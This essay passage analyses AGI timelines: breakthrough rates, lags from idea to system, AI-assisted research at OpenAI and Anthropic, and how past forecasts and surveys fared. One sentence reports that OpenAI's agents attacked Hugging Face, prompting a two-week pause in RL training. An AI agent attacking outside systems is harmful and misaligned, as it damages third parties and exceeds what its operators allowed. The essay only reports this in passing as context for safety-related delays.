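The kind of breakthrough Hassabis has in mind has therefore come about once every four years. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the same rate with a different list. It lists four landmarks in the 16 years since 2010: modern deep learning, the Transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, and reasoning.

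This is weak support, though, because four breakthroughs in 15 years are compatible, at 90% confidence, with a rate anywhere from one every 11 years to one every year and a half. Starting the count with AlexNet in 2012 also raises the rate. A count that started just after AlexNet would include only three advances as big as Hassabis's examples in 14 years.

None of the four came after 2017. If one came every four years on average, a gap as long as the nine and a half years since would have only about a 9% chance of happening. Perhaps big ideas have become rarer, or reasoning models should count as one. The next one may also have been published already, but its importance isn't obvious yet.

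A more basic problem is that AGI would need particular breakthroughs, whereas the tally includes any that researchers made. AlphaGo was a breakthrough, for example, but the chatbots of 2022 did not use its search method. If AGI needs only half of the breakthroughs that researchers make, the useful rate falls to one every eight years, and the median waits for one breakthrough and for two in sequence double to 5.5 and 13.4 years.

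*New Paradigms Won't Save You* avoids choosing a rate by using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the last advance of a given size came *T* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*).

The Transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. So even someone who thinks language models can't become AGI should allow a substantial chance that a replacement for them appears by about 2030.

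The essay treats these waits as upper bounds, because the field now has many more researchers and AI will help them. That seems too confident. Ideas may be getting harder to find, and the rule's estimate depends entirely on a single gap. Applied to the reasoning models of 2024, the rule would give a median wait of two years.

### From an idea to a working system

The Transformer paper appeared in June 2017. OpenAI published GPT-3 three years later and released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the paper. Reasoning models led much sooner to something people relied on. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and Karpathy says coding agents began to work in December 2025, about 15 months later.

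According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, most of the time between the Transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and developers already have the computing power now. A laboratory willing to bet on a new idea in 2030 could therefore use it to train a very large model almost immediately. If scaling stopped working, according to the essay, there would be only a few months of confusion while laboratories tried proposals they already had.

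That may be too optimistic for some ideas. The reasoning models reused the existing network design and existing pretrained models, which helps explain the short lag. A replacement for the language model, of the kind LeCun wants, would need new training data and software, and developers would have to learn how to scale it. Besides scaling, ChatGPT's developers had to work out how to train a model on human feedback. Sometimes an idea also has to wait for hardware. LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network used the type of design that made AlexNet succeed 23 years later.

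Safety work can also add to the lag. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause was short compared with the other delays, but a more capable system might require a longer one.

A lag of one to five years therefore seems reasonable. Counting from the end of 2026, and keeping the rate of one breakthrough every four years, the median dates are:

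| What AGI still needs | With a one-year lag | With a five-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |
| Two, sought in sequence | Late 2034 | Late 2038 |
| Two, sought in parallel | Late 2032 | Late 2036 |

Adding four years of lag delays AGI by about as much as requiring one more breakthrough, but public debate is almost entirely about the number of breakthroughs.

### The Median Group's model of insights

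In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, published an interactive model that also used the number of missing ideas to estimate dates. To separate ideas from computing power, the group defined an insight as an advance in understanding that improves what a system can do without using more resources. It then listed the major insights in the history of AI. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the group included insights at least as significant as the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, and fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945.

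The user then had to say what fraction of the necessary insights people had already found. If that fraction is *f* and insights have accumulated steadily for *T* years, the remaining time is

*T* · (1 − *f*) / *f*.

In 2018 *T* was 73 years. Someone who thought people had found 90% of the insights would expect AGI in about eight years. At 50% the answer is 73 years, and at 10% it is 657. The formula doesn't use the number of insights on the list, so the result depends almost entirely on the user's guess at the percentage already found.

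Users who didn't want to guess could choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the number still missing is enormous. Epoch AI reports the resulting probabilities as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000, though it had to interpolate some of the figures in its review. With a Pareto distribution, the chance that AGI takes more than *t* years is

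(*T* / (*T* + *t*))^*α*.

An exponent *α* of about 0.22 reproduces Epoch AI's three probabilities to within a percentage point and gives a median of about the year 3650. With an exponent of 1, the formula becomes Lindy's law again, and the same history gives a median of 2091. So the late median comes mostly from the assumed shape of the distribution rather than from the list of insights.

Another weakness is the straight line, which Epoch AI notes could be too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, or too pessimistic if greater investment speeds up discovery. The model also counts small and large insights equally. It separates ideas from computing power, which is artificial because ideas such as deep learning became useful only once enough computing power was available. Epoch AI's staff divided their confidence among five such models and gave this one 3%.

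They gave more weight, 28%, to a model by Tom Davidson that doesn't count insights. Davidson treated the years since the field began in 1956 as a series of failed attempts to build AGI, and asked how likely the next attempts were to succeed. According to Epoch AI, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Both models predate the recent gains, and both allow for the possibility that AGI needs several breakthroughs nobody has foreseen. Hassabis's "one or two" excludes that possibility, which is a large part of why his dates are so much earlier.

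### What rate the forecasts imply

A number of breakthroughs and a date can also be used to calculate a rate. In January 2026 Hassabis expected one or two breakthroughs and gave AGI five to ten years. Taking the middle of each range, that is 1.5 breakthroughs in 7.5 years, or 0.2 a year, close to the historical rate for ideas of that size. In October he gave a range of two to three years. If he still expected one or two breakthroughs, the rate would have to be 0.6 a year, three times as fast. Allowing a year to scale the ideas up raises the two rates to 0.23 and 1.0 a year, which makes the difference larger.

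He could have had a smaller count in mind by then. His even odds in April imply an average of 0.75 breakthroughs, which would require only 0.3 a year. Or DeepMind may have made one of the discoveries privately. That would leave zero or one, an average of 0.5, and bring the required rate back to 0.2 a year. His public statements don't settle which of these it was.

A best guess of two to three years is also compatible with his April odds if he left out the cases where AGI takes longer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs no breakthrough, a 25% chance that it needs one and a 25% chance that it needs two in sequence. If breakthroughs come once every four years on average, there is a 65% chance that researchers will make all the necessary ones within two and a half years. Someone with these beliefs could sensibly tell a reporter "two to three years", but should add that there is about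 a one-in-three chance of a longer wait.

The middle of Karpathy's estimate is four more updates to the training algorithms in ten years, or 0.4 a year. Advances of roughly that size have arrived more often than that since 2012. This fits his view that engineering will take more of the time than discovery.

Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years is surprisingly narrow for someone waiting on an undiscovered principle. The top of his range is four times the bottom. In the steady-rate model, the top of the 90% range for a single breakthrough is nearly 60 times the bottom, and the ratio falls to four only with about six breakthroughs in sequence. He gave the range off the cuff and never said how likely it was to be right, but if he meant it seriously, he must think the search is well under way and fairly predictable.

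### How much research AI already does

Hassabis told Axios in May that coding agents were making DeepMind's engineers much more productive. If AI speeds up research enough, the historical rate is too low and all the waits above are too long.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions, so its job would differ from the intern's.

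OpenAI's use of agents has grown. In August, its research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, a ratio that had been below one before June. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 worth of agents a day at public prices. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI points out that it had much more computing power too. But people still decide which ideas to pursue. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

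Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large pieces under close direction. It isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Ghaffary, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of later models.

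A share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. The Next Web, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reported that people's review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% in which it collaborates also went twice as fast, the figure would be about 2.4. The same index is compatible with either result. To triple the speed, as Hassabis's October date would require if his count hadn't changed, AI would have to remove two-thirds of the total time.

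According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges other weaknesses in the index, namely the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's own work. Staff surveys are not obviously better. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR cited the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and METR's own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

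Outsiders have little evidence beyond what the AI companies tell them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also warns that benchmark results may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the companies' evidence as patchy and voluntarily disclosed.

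### Faster experiments and new ideas

The rate of breakthroughs depends on how many ideas researchers test and how likely each idea is to be a breakthrough. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly about testing. Karpathy's "autoresearch" is a clear example of such testing. An agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small Transformer, runs it and checks a fixed measure such as the training loss. Such a loop can find many improvements overnight, but a person has already chosen the system to improve and the measure of success.

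In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test the harder part. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credits for chips to answer each question. An author of each paper then graded the result.

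The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were good, and the reviewers said these hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them within ten hours when they seemed to fail, and settled for less interesting ones. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their model budget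 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

This is direct evidence against the idea that agents in mid-2026 could find a breakthrough on their own, but it comes from only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, agents could speed it up greatly without any good ideas of their own.

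Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether such help could feed on itself. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any more people or computing power if

*a* + *b* · *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when algorithms are already 1% better. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The other two terms describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up algorithmic improvement. A 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI *c*% more capable, and a 1% gain in AI capability raises the pace of improvement by *b*%.

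Using Epoch AI's index of capabilities, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. They think this gain has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also warn that shortages of computing power, data or human judgment could weaken the loop.

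AI could still affect the rate without reaching that threshold. At 9% a point, a gain of eight points would double research productivity. But Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach a given result. The computing power needed to match GPT-2's training loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Many small improvements can produce such a fall, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone has an idea as big as the Transformer. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that AI could advance quickly at some kinds of optimization and not at others.

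The benefit of faster experiments therefore depends on how much of the wait for a breakthrough is spent on testing. Suppose researchers spend two of the average four years per breakthrough arriving at the right idea and two proving that it works. If AI made the testing ten times as fast and did nothing else, the average would fall to 2.2 years, so the rate would nearly double. Even with instant testing, the average would still be two years. If computing power is the main bottleneck for testing ideas, as Hassabis says, AI agents would help less than this unless they also used that power more efficiently. Faster testing alone would help little if, as Sutskever thinks, the field has more companies than ideas.

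The next table shows the effect of doubling the rate. In the last column, purely for illustration, the rate starts at 0.25 a year and doubles every two years, as it might if AI kept getting better at research.

| What AGI still needs | 0.25 a year | 0.5 a year | 0.25 a year, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 2.8 (0.2 to 12) | 1.4 (0.1 to 6.0) | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.7) |
| Two, sought in sequence | 6.7 (1.4 to 19) | 3.4 (0.7 to 9.5) | 3.5 (1.2 to 5.8) |
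| Two, sought in parallel | 4.9 (1.0 to 15) | 2.5 (0.5 to 7.4) | 2.9 (0.9 to 5.2) |

*Median wait in years, with the 90% range in brackets.*

Doubling the rate of breakthroughs once halves every wait. A rate that keeps growing shortens the shortest waits less but removes most of the very long ones, so anyone who expects AI research to keep accelerating has good reason to dismiss dates in the 2040s. Neither change shortens the time needed to scale an idea up. If that takes two years, doubling the rate cuts the median for one breakthrough from 4.8 years to 3.4, a reduction of less than a third.

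## How far insiders' estimates can be trusted

Leaders of AI companies base their predicted dates for AGI partly on experiments that outsiders can't see. But anyone can check how their earlier forecasts turned out, and how other people's did over the same period.

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of progress with his own expectations and those of AI company leaders, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. The experts had come closer but had also expected it to be slower than it was. The company leaders were nearly alone in being too optimistic, and Todd thinks they were only slightly so. He writes that anyone who took "six months" from a company leader to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

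Some of his examples are forecasts for LEAP, a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
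| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, a score that rises from 2% to 4% may later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but he expected it to go from 10% to about 12%.

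AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced its proof for one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another prize problem. If both proofs stand, the researchers' median estimate was about 28 years too late.

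Todd's rule of thumb still allows for developments taking up to three times as long as the leaders predicted. If the same factor applied to AGI, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. That would be a large error for anyone making plans, and nobody knows whether a rule based on short forecasts holds for long ones.

### What the scoring leaves out

Todd could score only forecasts with a clear outcome, and many of those concern benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, and so leave out much of the mess of real work. He looked at the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time inside the company. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

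The four forecasts in the table also depend largely on the same thing, the pace of progress. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so someone who expected that would have done well on all four. That result should not count as four separate successes.

Some forecasters got the benchmarks about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong for 2025, although it fits 2026 better.

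A good forecasting record may show only that someone expected a trend to continue. In a tournament that began in 2022, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

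Breakthroughs don't follow trend lines, so none of this tests whether anyone can predict one. Few forecasts of breakthroughs have been scored. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts and their outcomes, includes a forum user's prediction that a particular line of research would, within six months, produce a small model that matched GPT-4 and kept updating its weights as it worked. That didn't happen. One person's failed forecast is too little to establish a track record, but it concerned continual learning, the ability that insiders most often say is missing.

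### Dates that company leaders missed

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. A little over seven months later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, concluded that this hadn't happened even at Anthropic, unless one counted very broadly, for example by including scripts that an AI runs once. Redwood thought 9 to 15 months was more likely. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* quotes Amodei as saying that October that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, a narrower claim than the original. Anthropic reported that AI wrote just over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction.

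One such miss shouldn't count for too much. Redwood's author read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance that it would happen within six months, and estimated that a sceptic had gained "a little over 1 bit" on him. One bit means that the result was twice as likely on the sceptic's forecast as on Amodei's. That is a reason to trust the sceptic somewhat more, but it would take several such results to settle the matter. Zvi's *AI #194* makes the related point that even if a forecaster's medians are well calibrated, half of the events will come later than the median.

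Anthropic itself told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. It defined these much as Amodei defines his country of geniuses. That date hasn't quite passed, but by February 2026 Amodei's hunch was one to three years, so the company's expected date had become the early end of his range.

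AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression of such forecasts than Todd does. By August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, and only one had come true. That was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky doesn't run an AI company. The four misses were:

- Amodei's forecast about code
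- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years

AI models check the ledger's verdicts, so the verdicts need some confirmation. Musk's prediction clearly failed, since in January 2026 Hassabis could still list several basic human abilities that AI lacked. Whether Altman's failed is more debatable, because Karpathy says that coding agents began to work in December 2025. The ledger is also meant to record the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. That selection makes insiders look worse, while the choice of benchmarks may make them look better.

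Hinton's forecast failed on employment, the measure used in the ledger, because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That failure is relevant to definitions of AGI based on work. Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people in the industry were clearly right that AI would improve very fast, but that the growth and job losses they predicted have yet to appear. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but points out that most forecasters didn't expect one by now.

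Detailed forecasts of very fast progress have come fairly close. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months in reality. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

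In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews credits these forecasters with an older success. In 2015, before the Transformer existed, the case for powerful AI depended on abstract reasoning and long extrapolations. He distrusted this approach, but it turned out to work very well. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong.

Some of this success is due to selection. Amodei and Altman run two of the largest AI companies partly because they bet on scaling and it worked. If scaling had stalled in 2020, other people would be running the leading laboratories, and they would be the ones with a record of successful predictions. Past success is still evidence of good judgment, but weaker evidence than if someone had chosen these forecasters before the results came in.

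### What wider groups expect

In surveys, people outside the leading companies mostly give later dates for AGI than insiders do, or express more doubt about present methods. AAAI (2025), an association of AI researchers, asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its latest survey. The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the forecasting site Metaculus keeps a running estimate. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small survey by the news site Cybernews.

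| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475 people, 67% academic and 19% corporate; published March 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | When unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
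| AI Impacts | The same survey | When machines could take over every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters, April and May 2026 | When AI will outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | When a "general AI system" will pass a set of tests, one of which is assembling a model car | October 2032 |
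| Cybernews | 103 researchers, October 2026 | Whether a system as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% said yes, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they may be |

The two answers from AI Impacts are 56 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close, and AI Impacts can't fully explain why they aren't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that getting a single date from such a survey requires judgment. Each researcher gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and each step has more than one reasonable method.

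These dates also shift with events. In 2016, AI Impacts' estimate of when AI could do every task was 2061, and it had hardly moved by 2022. It then fell to 2047 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and to 2042 in the next round. A survey from December 2024 can't account for the following two years, including the mathematics that the same researchers had expected in the 2050s. Portfolio notes that the survey probably also underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

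The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is less optimistic than it looks because it assumes AGI arrives this century. The panel's median chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%. Half of that chance falls by 2050, so the experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by then. The definition is also demanding, since a system that was better than nearly every lawyer and engineer but worse than most translators wouldn't meet it.

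No survey seems to have asked researchers how many breakthroughs remain. Cybernews came closest, and 54 of its 103 respondents (52.4%) thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Even if they were a random sample, that figure would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. But 68 respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of them must also have thought it needed a breakthrough. They may think, as Hassabis apparently did in January, that the breakthrough is necessary but not far away.

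The AAAI result is compatible with even more of the views in this debate. A respondent could answer "unlikely" because, like LeCun, they expect a new paradigm, or because they expect continual learning to need one modest invention. Even someone who agreed with Amodei about the technology might answer "unlikely" if they didn't count new kinds of RL as scaling. The 76% is therefore a poor estimate of how many researchers think something large is missing.

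Insiders don't all agree with their leaders. Zvi's *AI #191* mentions a poll in which 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Zvi thinks the share should have been over 95%. The other 42% presumably don't expect a "country of geniuses" by then if they don't expect even one such discovery.

### Who gains from each answer

A company that spends heavily on computing power needs investors to believe that scaling will keep working. Zvi's *AI #192* reported that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October 2026 and has arranged $63 billion of debt for AI chips. Sutskever and LeCun have each founded a company that is unlikely to outspend the largest laboratories, so their investors need to believe that a new idea matters more than scale. Either belief helps Hassabis, because Google has both the chips and a long record of inventing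 things, but he has said that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and economists prepare.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warn that AGI is close have also helped the companies, by giving them free publicity and helping to make them very rich on a promise they haven't kept. Critics have a stake in the question too. Marcus has argued for years that deep learning has serious limits, so his reputation would suffer if scaling produced AGI.

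An interest in a claim makes the claim less informative, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. By Bayes' rule,

odds after hearing a claim = odds before × *P*(they say it, if true) / *P*(they say it, if false).

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within three years, and a chief executive tells you that it will. If there is a 90% chance he would say this if it were true and an 80% chance he would say it if it were false, your estimate should rise only to about 33%. If a more careful speaker says the same thing, and the chances are 60% if it were true and 10% if it were false, your estimate should rise from 30% to 72%.

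People may also acquire a financial interest because of what they already believe. Those who thought scaling would work had good reason to found companies that scale up models, and Sutskever left OpenAI before he founded SSI. If their views are sincere, their investments show what they believe, but not whether they are right.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Altman was leading a company built on scaling when he said in 2023 that AGI needed another breakthrough, and he admitted in 2026 that language models were much worse than people at long tasks that call for judgment. Sutskever conceded that the current approach could earn his competitors enormous revenues. Amodei volunteered that he was unsure about work that nobody can quickly check. None of these remarks would help raise money. A forecast with a date and a measurable outcome can also embarrass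 its author, so Amodei's failed prediction about code was more useful than Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era", which nothing could prove wrong.

Some insiders have risked money or given up jobs, which makes them hard to dismiss as salesmen. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose about $2 million in shares rather than accept a clause that would have stopped him from criticizing the company, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry hadn't understood the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence, according to Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). But sincere people can still make inaccurate forecasts. The timetable in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo later wrote with colleagues, has so far been too fast.

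### How headlines change an estimate

Many readers see only the headlines about these estimates, which may leave out important details. Patel titled his interview with Karpathy "AGI is still a decade away", although Karpathy's ten-year estimate was for an agent one could hire. Twyman later wrote in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Karpathy had called AI "slop" and said AGI was a decade off. Someone who read only that would find Karpathy's enthusiasm for coding agents two months later much more surprising than it was.

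Tom's Guide ran a headline that human-level AI could arrive "by 2028", but the article gives Hassabis's estimate as 2028 or 2029. News reports also often left out his hedges about breakthroughs and gave only the number.

The AAAI survey asked whether scaling up current approaches would be enough to achieve AGI, but some news coverage changed its meaning. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* replaced "current approaches" with language models in its headline, though the article described the question correctly. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* strayed further from the survey. A researcher who thinks that language models need one more component, which was roughly Hassabis's view in January 2026, could be among the 76% who doubted that scaling would be enough and still not believe that the path is wrong.
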